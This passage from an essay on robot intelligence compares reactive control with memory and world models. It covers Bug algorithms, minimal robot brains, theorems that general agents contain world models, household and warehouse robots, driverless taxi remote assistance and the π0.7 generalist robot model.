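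George Mason University lecture notes classify the Bug algorithms as reactive control. This is fair if a reactive controller may keep a little memory, but the stored points are representations, and the algorithms don't work without them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Motion* notes that the algorithms assume perfect positioning. A real robot that estimates its position by path integration accumulates error, and after a long circuit it may not recognise the point where it started. The proofs also assume a flat surface, where a robot can go round an obstacle only to the left or to the right, whereas a drone has infinitely many ways round.

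### The smallest sufficient brain

The corridor and the Bug algorithms each needed a separate argument. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) set out a general theory of how small a robot's internal system can be. They take the body and sensors as fixed and begin with a robot that forgets nothing. After k sensor readings, its history is the list o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₖ of every reading o and action a.

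Complete histories soon become impractical. With only two possible readings and two possible actions, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible histories of ten readings and the nine actions between them. A real robot therefore keeps a summary, which Sakcak and colleagues call an information state. An information transition system consists of the possible summaries and the rule for updating them. The information state is much like m in a = π(o, m), but it also incorporates the current reading, so the policy can choose an action from the information state alone.

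A summary is sufficient, in their sense, if the robot can keep it up to date without going back to the full history. More exactly, if two histories have the same summary, they must still have the same summary after the same action and reading are added to both. A robot that gives every history the same summary passes this test but can't do anything useful, so the summaries must also differ between histories that the task requires the robot to treat differently.

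In the T-shaped corridor, the robot has three actions: drive forward, turn left and turn right. Suppose it summarises each history by its next action. In the corridor, the summary is "forward" whichever side the lamp was on. When the reading changes to "junction", the correct turn depends on the lamp's side, which "forward" doesn't record, so the summary isn't sufficient. Splitting "forward" into "forward, lamp on the left" and "forward, lamp on the right" makes it sufficient. Apart from the starting state, there are now four information states, which take two bits. One bit only records whether the robot is at the junction, which the sensors already report, so the robot has to remember only the other bit, which records the lamp's side.

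Splitting also produces the smallest system. The procedure starts with the distinctions the task demands, splits any summary whose histories lead to different summaries after the same action and reading, and continues until nothing needs splitting. Every split is unavoidable, so the result has no unnecessary distinctions. Sakcak and colleagues rely on their earlier theorem that if the same state and input always lead to the same next state, as they do for complete histories, the smallest sufficient refinement of the original distinctions exists and is unique up to relabelling. Two engineers who found it would group the histories identically, even if they named the states differently.

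The theory also covers tasks in which the robot only watches. In one example, a robot moves around a ring-shaped track with gates that alternate between red and green. An observer receives the colours of the gates the robot crosses and has to tell whether the robot has always gone the same way round. If the robot turns back, it crosses the same gate twice, so the same colour comes up twice in a row. Until that happens, the observer has to remember the colour of the last gate to recognise a repeat. The smallest observer has four states: nothing seen yet, last gate red, last gate green, and "it has turned".

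Controlling something can take less memory than observing it. A robot that has to keep circling the track in the same direction needs only three states instead of four. It can choose which colour of gate to pass through and which to bounce off. If it passes only green gates after a red one, and only red gates after a green one, it never turns back. It does this without tracking its position or even its direction.

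Another of their examples, an L-shaped corridor of unknown size, shows that the memory a robot needs depends on what it has to know at the end. The robot starts at one end and moves right one step at a time until it can go no further, then up until it can go no further. To reach the far end, it only has to remember whether it has passed the corner, but to report where it ends up, it has to make the same moves and also count its steps. If each arm can be anything from 1 to 100 steps long, there are 10,000 possible corridors, and telling them apart takes 14 bits.

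Estimating a quantity from noisy readings can also take little memory. The Kalman filter, a standard method for this, reduces all past readings to a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty. For a position on a flat floor, these take five numbers to store, however many readings came before. This summary is sufficient when movement and sensing follow linear equations and the errors follow a bell curve. Real robots often satisfy neither condition exactly.

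Some tasks require a lot of memory even from the smallest system that can do them. For example, a robot that has to leave a featureless corridor by taking exactly as many steps back as it took in needs a different state for every possible number of steps. If there is no limit on the corridor's length, no finite memory is enough.

*The Limits of Learning and Planning* (Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle, 2022), which presents an earlier version of the theory, described a minimal sufficient system as one from which nothing can be removed without making the task unsolvable. This is too strong if the robot can change its policy. A robot that drives down the middle of the T-shaped corridor needs one bit of memory, but the wall-following robot has the same sensors and finds the charger without it. The 2023 paper instead shows that each successful policy has a smallest system that produces the same actions.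 It leaves open how to find that system in general and how much more memory the best policies need than merely adequate ones.

The theory is an encouraging but incomplete answer to whether a robot needs human-level cognition. It defines exactly what "as much memory as the task requires, and no more" means. In practice, an engineer can prove an upper limit on that memory by building a controller that works, but proving that less would not be enough requires ruling out every policy that uses less.

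### When an agent must contain a world model

All these robots have a single job. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked what a machine must contain if people can give it many different goals. *General agents contain world models* responds to Brooks by name, in particular to the idea behind the slogan that the world is its own best model. The researchers read him as holding that all intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations, a stronger claim than he accepted by 1991.

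Richens and colleagues study a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities, each with a limited error.

A goal is a chain of subgoals or a choice between such chains. One chain might be reaching the table, gripping a cup and having the cup in hand a moment later. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. The agent's maximum failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

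The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's grip on a wet cup holds with probability P, and the robot can put the cup down and try again. The robot succeeds if it first turns left and the grip then holds in at most k of the next five tries, or if it first turns right and the grip then holds in more than k. The first turn commits the robot to one of these outcomes. It can't influence how often the grip holds, so the best it can do is choose the more likely outcome.

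If k is 0, "more than k" is usually the better bet, and if k is 5, "at most k" is certain to win. The robot switches from the first bet to the second at some value of k in between. That value is close to the median number of successful grips, which is roughly 5P, so dividing it by five gives an estimate of P. Anyone who can ask the robot enough of these questions can do this for every action in every state and rebuild the full table of probabilities, just by watching the robot's first action each time.

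Theorem 1 gives the largest possible error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each try takes two subgoals and the opening turn takes one, so a goal with five tries has depth 11, and a goal with fifty tries has depth 101. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error at depth 11 is at most √(0.5/(10 × 0.9)), or about 0.24. At depth 101 it is at most √(0.5/(100 × 0.9)), or about 0.07.

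These limits are cautious. With five tries and P = 0.5, the robot has to change sides at k = 2 or k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6, so the actual error is 0.1. With fifty tries, it has to change sides at k = 25, which gives an estimate of exactly 0.5.

The formula also shows that an agent can be bad at its goals and still contain an accurate model, as long as the goals are deep enough. At depth 1,001, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has the same error limit of 0.07. But if the grip fails only once in a thousand tries, the estimate of that probability at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 could be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true value. An agent can therefore meet the standard and still have a poor model of rare accidents, which matter a great deal for a robot that works near people.

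Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and recovered a model from each agent's choices alone. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. However, the agents had learned explicit models and used them to plan, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract an existing model but doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

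Richens and colleagues object that an older result, the good regulator theorem, proves much less than it seems to. Conant and Ashby, who published it in 1970, concluded that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count this rule as the model, even if it prescribes the same action in every state. By that standard, a valve welded open is a model of the factory around it if leaving it open is the best policy. Unlike the table of probabilities in Theorem 1, the valve couldn't be used to predict anything about the factory.

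### Goals that need no model

Theorem 2 covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. Even a perfect agent's choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If two grips on a cup hold with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the agent picks the first, as it would if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1.

The proof also uses a world in which every action has the same chance of success. Any choice is then perfect, whatever that chance is, so nobody can work out the chance from the agent's behaviour. This fits the reflexes in Brooks's robots well. A robot that stops when something is directly ahead chooses based on the next moment and doesn't need to know how likely a collision is.

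The Bug algorithms appear at first to contradict Theorem 1. The robot can reach any target on the plane, and someone could tell it to visit a hundred in order, a goal of depth 100. Yet it knows nothing about the obstacles in advance.

A robot can achieve these goals without a model because they have no deadline and don't involve a choice. In a finite world where every state is reachable from every other, even a robot that wanders at random will eventually visit any hundred places in order. It has to keep moving, but it doesn't need to know what each action does. The goals in the proof, however, require the agent to commit at the start to one of two outcomes, and it can only do that well if it knows which is more likely. A Bug robot would have no basis for choosing. Deep goals therefore require a model only when the agent must also judge what will probably happen.

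### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of the world. Neither assumption suits real robots. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet gives nothing away, and it still wins at least half as often as the best possible agent. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the likelier side whenever the difference is large enough, and an observer who knows how often it picks each side can again find roughly where the preference changes. The guarantee is weaker, as the limits for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 show:

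| Goal depth | Tries | Largest error, no random choices | Largest error, random choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

At depth 11, the limit for random choices is useless, because guessing 0.5 for every probability would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The two limits are close only for very deep goals.

Cifuentes also shows that the bets can be much simpler. A goal about how many of five grips hold covers all 32 possible sequences of successes and failures, but it is enough for the agent to do well on bets between two sequences, such as three successes in a row against five failures in a row. For agents that don't choose at random, the error then shrinks even faster as the depth increases.

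The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. In Cifuentes's version, the result holds even for an effectively blind agent, to which every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the true states. A blind robot can still bet on how often its grip will hold, and to bet well it needs to know the probability, even if it never finds out whether it won. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and notes that the blind agent would need no knowledge of the world if the goals referred only to what it observes.

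Both ways of stating goals are realistic for robots. People want the cups to be on the tray, whatever the camera shows, so goals about the true state are natural. But many simple controllers work towards a sensor reading, as a bee does when it keeps the optic flow constant, and the extension doesn't imply that they need a model. Cifuentes also points out that the proof gives the agent unlimited time. The agent's best strategy after the opening move is to act at random until the right situation comes up. The result might not hold if slow success counted for less, as it does for any robot with a battery.

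### Stored memories and built-in knowledge

The theory of minimal robot brains and the world-model theorems seem to conflict because they are about different things. Sakcak and colleagues ask how much a robot must keep in its memory, m, from its current run. Richens and colleagues ask how much knowledge of the world its policy, π, must contain. In their proof, the agent's first action reveals its model, before the agent has anything to remember. A robot could have a detailed world model and no memory of the last five minutes. In the T-shaped corridor, m records which side the lamp is on, while π contains the designer's rule that the charger is on the same side.

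The theorems imply that a machine must contain more knowledge of its world as the range and depth of its goals increase. A rough calculation suggests that depth adds less to the memory required than range does. Narrowing a probability down to within 0.24 takes about one bit, and narrowing it down to within 0.07 takes not quite three, so ten times as many tries add less than two bits. Range adds more because a world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, while one with 40 states has 8,000. Most of these are zero in practice, and one law of physics can cover many cases, so a real machine could store them more compactly. Still, a robot that only grips wet cups can do without nearly all of them.

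Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. This is a serious objection to pursuing general machine intelligence by adding reflexes without modelling the world. It matters little for a vacuum cleaner or a homing drone, because the theorems do not require a world model in a machine with one goal, or with a few goals that never make it weigh one uncertain outcome against another.

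The theorems also don't show that the model is explicit. Suppose a programmer lists the winning side of every bet about the wet cup, and the robot looks up the answer. An observer could recover P from the list, so the robot would have a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, even though nothing in it predicts what a grip will do. For a machine with many goals, the list would become impossibly long and a compact predictor would be more practical, but that is an engineering argument that the theorems don't prove. Richens and colleagues say their result establishes only that the policy encodes a model, and that the agent need not use it to plan.

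Richens and colleagues introduce their work as a question about human-level AI, but their theorems are about goals and probabilities in a finite world, not human-level cognition. Their test agents planned with explicit world models, but they had no language and operated in a world with only 20 states.

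## Where simple control ran out

The theorem that general agents contain world models dates from 2025. By early 1988, when Brooks's robots were new, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh had argued informally for a similar conclusion, using household jobs such as making tea as examples. Since then, people have bought tens of millions of household robots, and Brooks has built humanoids, factory robots and warehouse robots, so we can now compare the objections with practical evidence.

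### Tea for six

Kirsh understood Brooks and his colleagues to claim that 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, someone who has the concept "red" can see that an apple is red and also consider painting the fence red. He argued about concepts rather than representations because the signals in the wires of Brooks's robots already varied with things outside the robot, and so counted as representations on a loose definition.

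Kirsh agreed that simple control can accomplish a lot, and he used a jigsaw puzzle to explain why. To place a tile, a player only has to see whether it fits, and one distinctive corner may be enough to tell. A correct tile never has to come out again, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. Simple control works when the useful cues are in view and easy to detect, and acting on them never causes trouble later.

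Kirsh listed five kinds of activity that often break these conditions. One is dealing with other agents, which often requires predicting what they will do. Another is preparing for things the senses can't yet detect. The others are following a recipe or advice that doesn't describe things from the robot's own viewpoint, solving problems such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator, and creative activity such as conversation.

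Reflexes could handle the pouring and stirring in making tea. But the job also requires matching the water, cups and biscuits to the number of guests, and loading the tray so that it stays stable on the way to the parlour. If there are six guests and the kettle holds enough for four, a robot that pours until the kettle is empty leaves two guests without tea.

Brooks's allies had an answer to the point about viewpoints. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game without giving each bee its own label. Pengi kept track of "the bee that is chasing me now", whether or not it was the same bee as two minutes earlier. This is a simple way to avoid bees, but it doesn't help much with serving tea. If one guest takes no milk, the robot has to connect the cup it fills in the kitchen with a particular person in the parlour.

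Kirsh also doubted that such robots could manage competing wants. He imagined one that opens the refrigerator and responds to what it sees, with hunger and thirst each building up like the charge on a capacitor until the stronger determines what it takes. Such a robot can't choose between a dull breakfast now and a voucher for a five-course lunch, a decision that involves taste, diet, comfort and timing. Brooks's group added ways to turn whole sets of behaviours on and off, including one modelled on lobster hormones. These could make a robot stop exploring and recharge, but comparing a meal now with a better one later is a different problem. In 1991 Brooks still regarded it as a research problem to keep a robot from switching rapidly between inconsistent behaviours.

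The objection about learning has held up better. A routine that finds cola cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny curved surface won't find a coffee cup, so a programmer has to write another. Brooks could cite a six-legged robot that learned to walk in a minute or two, after about 20 trials per leg. But the robot already had the leg movements and learned only when to use them. Brooks reported that his group had tried and failed to get robots to acquire new behaviours through simulated evolution.

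Kirsh's last example was a radio repairer who tries the usual fixes, then reasons about the cause if they don't work. The same fault can need different repairs, so a robot with a short list of fallback behaviours will soon exhaust it. Brooks's robot Allen could choose another destination whenever it was stuck, because any destination would do. A tea-making robot that finds no cups in the cupboard has to work out whether to look in the dishwasher, wash some or ask.

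Kirsh concluded that any plausible household robot would need symbolic representations at least sometimes. Brooks disagreed. In 1991 he denied privately expecting that robots would need a mixture of reflexes and reasoning, and said that his approach could cover "the whole story", though he called this an empirical question. The evidence since then favours Kirsh on households. But Kirsh's argument is about symbols, which a machine can have without coming anywhere near human-level cognition. Shakey, for example, combined symbols in the way Kirsh describes but could barely cross a room.

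### Absent and abstract things

In *Doing without representing?* (1994), the philosophers Clark and Toribio offered a shorter test than Kirsh's list. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent or abstract.

Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, explains both terms. A thing is absent if it sends no signal that could guide the behaviour, as with distant, past, future and merely possible things. For example, tomorrow's coffee is absent even while a shopper is reaching for the beans. A thing is abstract if its signals are too varied or confusing to use directly. The pope's belongings are abstract because a ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike, and none of them obviously looks like the pope's.

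A robot that clears tables meets both kinds. A cup hidden behind a jug is absent from the robot's view. Finished cups are an abstract category, because an empty espresso cup and a half-full mug of cold tea share no visible feature that distinguishes them from a drink somebody still wants.

Clark and Toribio give an example from macaques. A high-ranking female tends to support monkeys that groom her, so other monkeys avoid fights with an animal they have seen grooming her. They still avoid these fights long after the grooming has ended, when nothing in view marks the animal as dangerous. It seems they must have stored what they saw.

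Clark and Toribio left open the possibility that a robot without representations could solve such problems. But they argued that Brooks's robots worked in places where the necessary signals were present, so their success couldn't support a claim about cognition in general. This criticism is fair, and Brooks's group had already partly accepted it. Their robot Toto stored a map, which let it head for a landmark that its sensors couldn't detect.

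A later reply was that people store less than they think. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) cites an experiment in which people copied an arrangement of blocks. When the experimenters changed the arrangement while a subject was looking away, the subject noticed only the most drastic changes. The subjects evidently kept looking back instead of memorising the scene. This is good evidence that people avoid storing what they can look up, but the blocks were visible throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how people deal with things they can't see.

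Facchin, who openly opposes representations, admits that earlier replies to the challenge failed to convince the other side, and offers a new one. Facchin argues that the surroundings usually contain the information a task requires, contrary to what the challenge assumes. For example, a shopper can buy tomorrow's coffee by reading a shopping list and the signs over the aisles. This is useful advice for robot builders, since a barcode on a shelf can replace a good deal of memory. But somebody has to write the list and put up the signs, so the coffee is still represented, on paper instead of in the shopper's head.

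Representation-hungry problems also don't have to be difficult. An ant can't sense its nest for most of a foraging trip, but it finds its way back by keeping a running sum of its movements. The robot in the T-shaped corridor needed one bit of memory to respond to a lamp it could no longer detect. Clark and Toribio's test therefore shows where a purely reactive controller is likely to fail, but not how much more the task needs.

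### The robot vacuum cleaner

In 1991 Brooks used a floor-cleaning robot as an example of a machine whose behaviours must together achieve what its designer wants. In 2002 iRobot, which he co-founded, began selling the Roomba for about 200 dollars.

The early Roomba had no map. It started by driving in a widening spiral, which cleans an open patch of floor with little overlap. When it bumped into something, it followed the edge for a while, because straight runs across a room rarely clean along the walls. Then it crossed the room in straight lines, turning by a varying angle at each bump. Other sensors kept it from driving down the stairs. The first model relied on its owner to press a button for a small, medium or large room.

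We can estimate how well random driving cleans a floor. Suppose the floor consists of N equal patches and the robot cleans one at random in each step. The robot misses a given patch in one step with probability 1 − 1/N and in all n steps with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/N) when N is large. If k = n/N is the total area swept as a multiple of the floor's area, the robot cleans a share of about 1 − e^(−k) of the floor.

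For example, a robot that cleans a strip 17 centimetres wide at 30 centimetres a second sweeps about 3 square metres a minute. In a room of 18 square metres, the results are:

| Area swept, in room areas | Time | Random passes clean | Ideal mapped route cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 min | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 12 min | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 18 min | 95% | 100% |
| 4.6 | 28 min | 99% | 100% |

A real mapped route takes longer than six minutes because neighbouring strips have to overlap. If each strip overlaps the last by a fifth, the job takes seven and a half minutes.

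Random driving is good enough for a single room. The owner may not care whether the robot takes 8 minutes or 28, and the robot can pick up dust tomorrow that it misses today. If it cleans 86 percent of the floor each day and each day's misses are independent, it will miss a given spot two days in a row less than 2 percent of the time.

A whole home is harder for the same robot. With an hour of battery life, it sweeps 180 square metres, twice the floor area of a 90-square-metre home. Because it moves at random and covers some spots repeatedly, it cleans at most 86 percent of the floor, whereas a mapped route could cover everything in little more than half an hour. The robot also gets through doors only by chance. If it is 34 centimetres wide and a doorway is 80, its centre has to pass through a 46-centimetre gap. In a room of 4 by 4.5 metres, only about one crossing in 34 would get through,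 if the crossings end evenly along the walls. Some rooms will therefore get too much cleaning and others too little.

The robot's bumper responds in much the same way to clean and dirty floor, so the robot can't detect where it has been. Kirsh pointed out that many animals solve this problem by scent. A vacuum cleaner that could detect its own scent trail might cover a home efficiently with very little memory.

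Later models store the trail in a map instead. From 2010, Neato sold a vacuum cleaner that mapped rooms with a laser, and in 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba that did so with a camera. A map that divides 90 square metres into 5-centimetre squares has 36,000 squares and takes only 4.5 kilobytes at one bit per square. Keeping track of which square the robot is on is harder. Its wheels slip, so it has to keep correcting its estimated position by recognising walls or other features it has already recorded.

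A map also lets owners tell the robot to clean only the kitchen or to keep away from the dog's bowl. A robot that bounces at random needs barriers on the floor to do either. A vacuum cleaner with a map still has nothing like human-level cognition, so the change from bouncing to mapping supports claim A, that most robot tasks need much less than human cognition. But the change counts against the narrower idea that a robot can always use the world as its own model.

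iRobot had been selling mapping robots for years before it got into trouble, so its decline is not clear evidence against simple control. Chinese competitors offered good mapping robots at lower prices. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022 but abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators objected, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Slow adoption of laser mapping may have hurt its sales, but that effect is hard to separate from the effects of price, competition and the failed merger.

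### From Cog to the warehouse

Brooks started building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992, without first building anything comparable to a reptile or a mouse. The first, Cog, had only an upper body, with 21 joint movements. It could see, hear, and sense its balance and the position of its joints. Brooks and colleagues hoped it would become good at a variety of complex tasks, as people are.

Cog's builders still avoided explicit representations of the world and used no central model, which was the most controversial part of the 1980s design. But instead of adding each new ability by hand, they wanted Cog to learn in stages, as infants do, with help from people. For example, it learned which eye movement would centre a target in its view, then reused that knowledge when it practised pointing at the target with its arm. This made pointing easier to learn, which partly answers Kirsh's objection about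 learning.

By 1998 the group also had robot heads that could find a face, locate the eyes and copy a person's nod. This was progress in getting robots to interact with people, but the robots were still far from being able to make tea. Brooks and colleagues argued that their method would scale up to harder tasks, but their reported results don't show that it did.

Brooks's next humanoids were factory robots with arms but no legs. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that his company Rethink Robotics, founded in 2008, delivered thousands of these robots, named Baxter and Sawyer, to factories between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer in Oregon ran for 35,236 hours, equivalent to four years nonstop, before its owner shut it down in late 2025.

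The design of Baxter and Sawyer reflected Brooks's interest in using a robot's body to do some of what software would otherwise do. Pressing the emergency stop cut power to the arms, and a falling arm could have hurt someone underneath. The engineers therefore designed a circuit so that a falling arm turned its motor, which generated a current that strongly braked the arm. This brake needed no power supply or software control.

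The robots' tasks were much more conventional than Cog's. A factory worker could show Baxter a job by moving its arm by hand, and people programmed Sawyer with a behaviour tree, a branching set of steps and conditions. A behaviour tree is closer to Shakey's tables of conditions and actions than to layers that compete for the motors. Brooks had also given up trying to make the robot develop as a child does. A person chose the job, and the factory kept the parts roughly where the robot was set up to find them.

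Brooks's current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that they work all over North America with no remote operators, and that some customers don't let them communicate with the outside at all. In the 1980s he also wanted his robots to do all their computing on board and people to be free to walk through the robots' workspace. But a robot that takes goods to a chosen place in a warehouse has to know where that place is, so it can't be purely reactive, as the lower layers of Allen were.

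Anyone nearby can redirect a Robust AI robot by taking hold of its body or handlebar. Brooks contrasts this with driverless taxis, which depend on remote staff. His robots also depend on human judgement, but it comes from people who are already in the building and don't work for Robust AI. Brooks has a commercial interest in the comparison.

### The people behind a driverless taxi

A bystander can't turn a driverless taxi round by hand. Brooks describes three groups of people who help Waymo, the largest American service, with this and other problems. Customer agents answer passengers who report a fault. Remote staff can tell a car to do things such as turn left instead of right. Gig workers get about 20 dollars to go out and close a door that a passenger left open.

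A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 turned off many traffic lights, and stationary Waymo cars blocked busy intersections. Three days later, in a statement Brooks quotes, Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check". The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo promised to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

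This statement confirms the main part of Brooks's account, that the cars sometimes wait for a person and that there weren't enough people. It doesn't show that the cars needed help at most of the dark signals, because Waymo didn't say how many requests they made. Brooks also says that remote staff are believed to intervene every few miles, but he gives no source, and the companies don't advertise the rate. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time.

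In a power cut, all the cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a minute. About 17 people can keep up if the requests are evenly spaced. If a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, the company needs 100 people.

Brooks saw an empty Waymo try to squeeze past a delivery truck on the steep street outside his house. The truck was unloading a pallet that stuck out past its side. Brooks had to walk towards the car three times to make it back up. Eventually it turned round and left, and he thinks a remote worker had probably told it where to go. A human driver would have understood that the truck was going to stay there for a while. This is only one incident, but it fits Kirsh's point that dealing with other agents requires predicting what they will do.

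Driverless taxis use elaborate sensors and software and still fail in unusual situations, so these problems are not failures of simple control. The taxis' reliance on remote staff suggests that driving one needs human judgement at present, but only a small part of the time. One person can therefore serve many cars, which is cheaper than putting a driver in each, though Brooks is right that every call for help reduces the saving.

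In mid-2026 Brooks used these facts to review predictions he had made in 2018. He was judging himself, and a stricter judge would have marked him at least partly wrong on, for instance, his prediction that no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary places in a major US city before 2032. In 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco already looked and felt like such a service, but he didn't count his prediction as a miss, because people were still involved and the cars were less flexible about where they stopped.

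His judgement on homes is harder to dismiss. Brooks says that one company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but that nobody has demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that can get around almost any American home with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. The 55 million include robots with and without maps, and are robots delivered, not those still running. They succeeded partly because a vacuum cleaner can skip whatever it can't reach, and its owner can pull it out if it gets stuck under the sofa.

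### What defeats a simple controller

A purely reactive controller fails when the right action depends on hidden state, meaning facts that the sensors can't currently detect. Handling hidden state often takes little memory. A robot vacuum cleaner needs a few kilobytes to record where it has been, and Brooks's robot Herbert needed less. Herbert had rules such as "when going south through a door, turn left", with one set for the way out and another for the way back. It chose between the sets based on how far apart its fingers were, because on the way back they were holding a can.

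Herbert's rules also show that a long task isn't necessarily a hard one. Their designer had already worked out the route, so the robot didn't have to look ahead. An hour of cleaning a floor can be easier to control than ten minutes of making tea, because no pass over the carpet spoils a later one, while putting too little water in the kettle spoils the steps that follow. Simple control fails on long tasks when early actions limit later ones and the designer can't work out the right actions in advance.

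Rare events are harder to handle because there are so many kinds. Suppose a robot could meet 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, each of which comes up once in ten years. It would meet about 100 a year. If its builders write rules for 900 of the 1,000 kinds, it will still meet about ten situations a year that it can't handle, and a fleet of 1,000 robots will meet 10,000, or about 27 a day. This matters little for a vacuum cleaner, which can stop and beep, but a taxi that stops may block an ambulance.

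Simple control can handle instructions as long as people choose them from a list. The first Roomba offered three room sizes, and later ones let the owner pick a room on a map. Ordinary speech is harder because people refer to absent and abstract things all the time. If someone asks a robot to clean up where the children were eating, it can't work out where to go from a map of the floor alone, even a perfect one.

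## Generalist robot models compared with single-task controllers

A robot told to "clean up where the children were eating" has to connect that sentence with what its cameras show and with the movements of its arms. Roboticists now try to do this with one large neural network, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They hope that one such model can do many jobs. A single-task controller does only one, and somebody has to program or train another for the next.

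### From a camera image to a movement

A well-documented example of a generalist robot model is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). Four billion of them belong to Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language network that was trained on images and text before it controlled a robot. Another 860 million belong to a smaller network, the action expert, which produces the movements.

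The model receives up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". Each view comes with up to six earlier frames, one second apart, so the robot's visual memory goes back about six seconds. The vision-language network turns these inputs into lists of numbers, and the action expert uses them to produce 50 movement commands at once, which is one second of motion for a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

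The action expert uses flow matching, which starts with 50 random commands and shifts them all, in five passes, towards a movement a demonstrator might have made. Predicting the average demonstration would be simpler but can fail badly. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a jug and half round the right, the average path goes through the jug. With flow matching, the random starting commands determine which side the arm goes round.

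Most of the training is imitation. People steer robot arms by remote control, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the operator's next movements more probable, given what the cameras showed. Marshall and Barron rightly complain that such data are expensive. Physical Intelligence supplements them with failed attempts, runs by earlier models and videos of people doing chores.

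To keep the model from copying the failures, the company labels each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models to fold laundry, one with labels and one without on each of four sets of recordings: the best 30 percent, the best 50 percent, the best 80 percent and all of them. The models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while the extra data could make the models trained without them worse.

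The complete system has slow parts that interpret and fast parts that move:

| Part | What it produces | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Language policy | the next step in words, such as "pick up the peeler" | once per step |
| Image generator | a picture of how the scene should soon look | at least every 4 seconds |
| Vision-language-action model | 50 movement commands | every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds |
| Joint controllers | forces that move each joint to its commanded position | throughout |

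The joint controllers are purely reactive. Each pushes harder the further its joint is from the commanded position, and brakes harder the faster the joint moves. So even a robot with a 5-billion-parameter model relies on simple feedback to carry out its movements, much as Shakey did. Unlike the lowest layer of Brooks's robot Allen, these controllers do nothing useful when commands from higher layers stop.

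### What a robot's world model predicts

The builders of π0.7 call its image generator a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the competing uses of that term by what each model predicts. A policy predicts actions, a world model predicts their consequences, and an inverse model predicts which action led from one situation to another. All three can be derived from a single table of how often actions and outcomes occur together.

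Suppose a company has recorded a robot making 100 attempts to get a cup onto a tray. The robot lifted the cup in 80 attempts and succeeded in 72 of them. It pushed the cup in the other 20 and succeeded in 4. A policy that copies the recordings lifts 80 percent of the time, so it succeeds in 76 percent of attempts. An inverse model chooses each action as often as it appears among the successful attempts. Lifting accounts for 72 of the 76 successes, so the model lifts about 95 percent of the time and succeeds in about 86 percent of attempts. A world model predicts 90 percent success for lifting and 20 percent for pushing, so a planner that uses it always lifts and succeeds in 90 percent of attempts.

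π0.7 is closest to the inverse model. Asking for quality 5 works like asking what the robot did in the attempts that went well, and Ai and colleagues note that a picture of the goal turns the choice of movement into an inverse problem. The image generator itself takes no action as input. It draws how the scene should look after "open the fridge door", but can't compare what would happen if the arm reached over the jug or round it. In the strict sense, then, it is a source of goals more than a world model.

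In the training data, robots moved food from a fridge to a microwave but never back. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the goal pictures were critical to success, presumably because the generator had learned what food in a fridge looks like from a far wider range of images.

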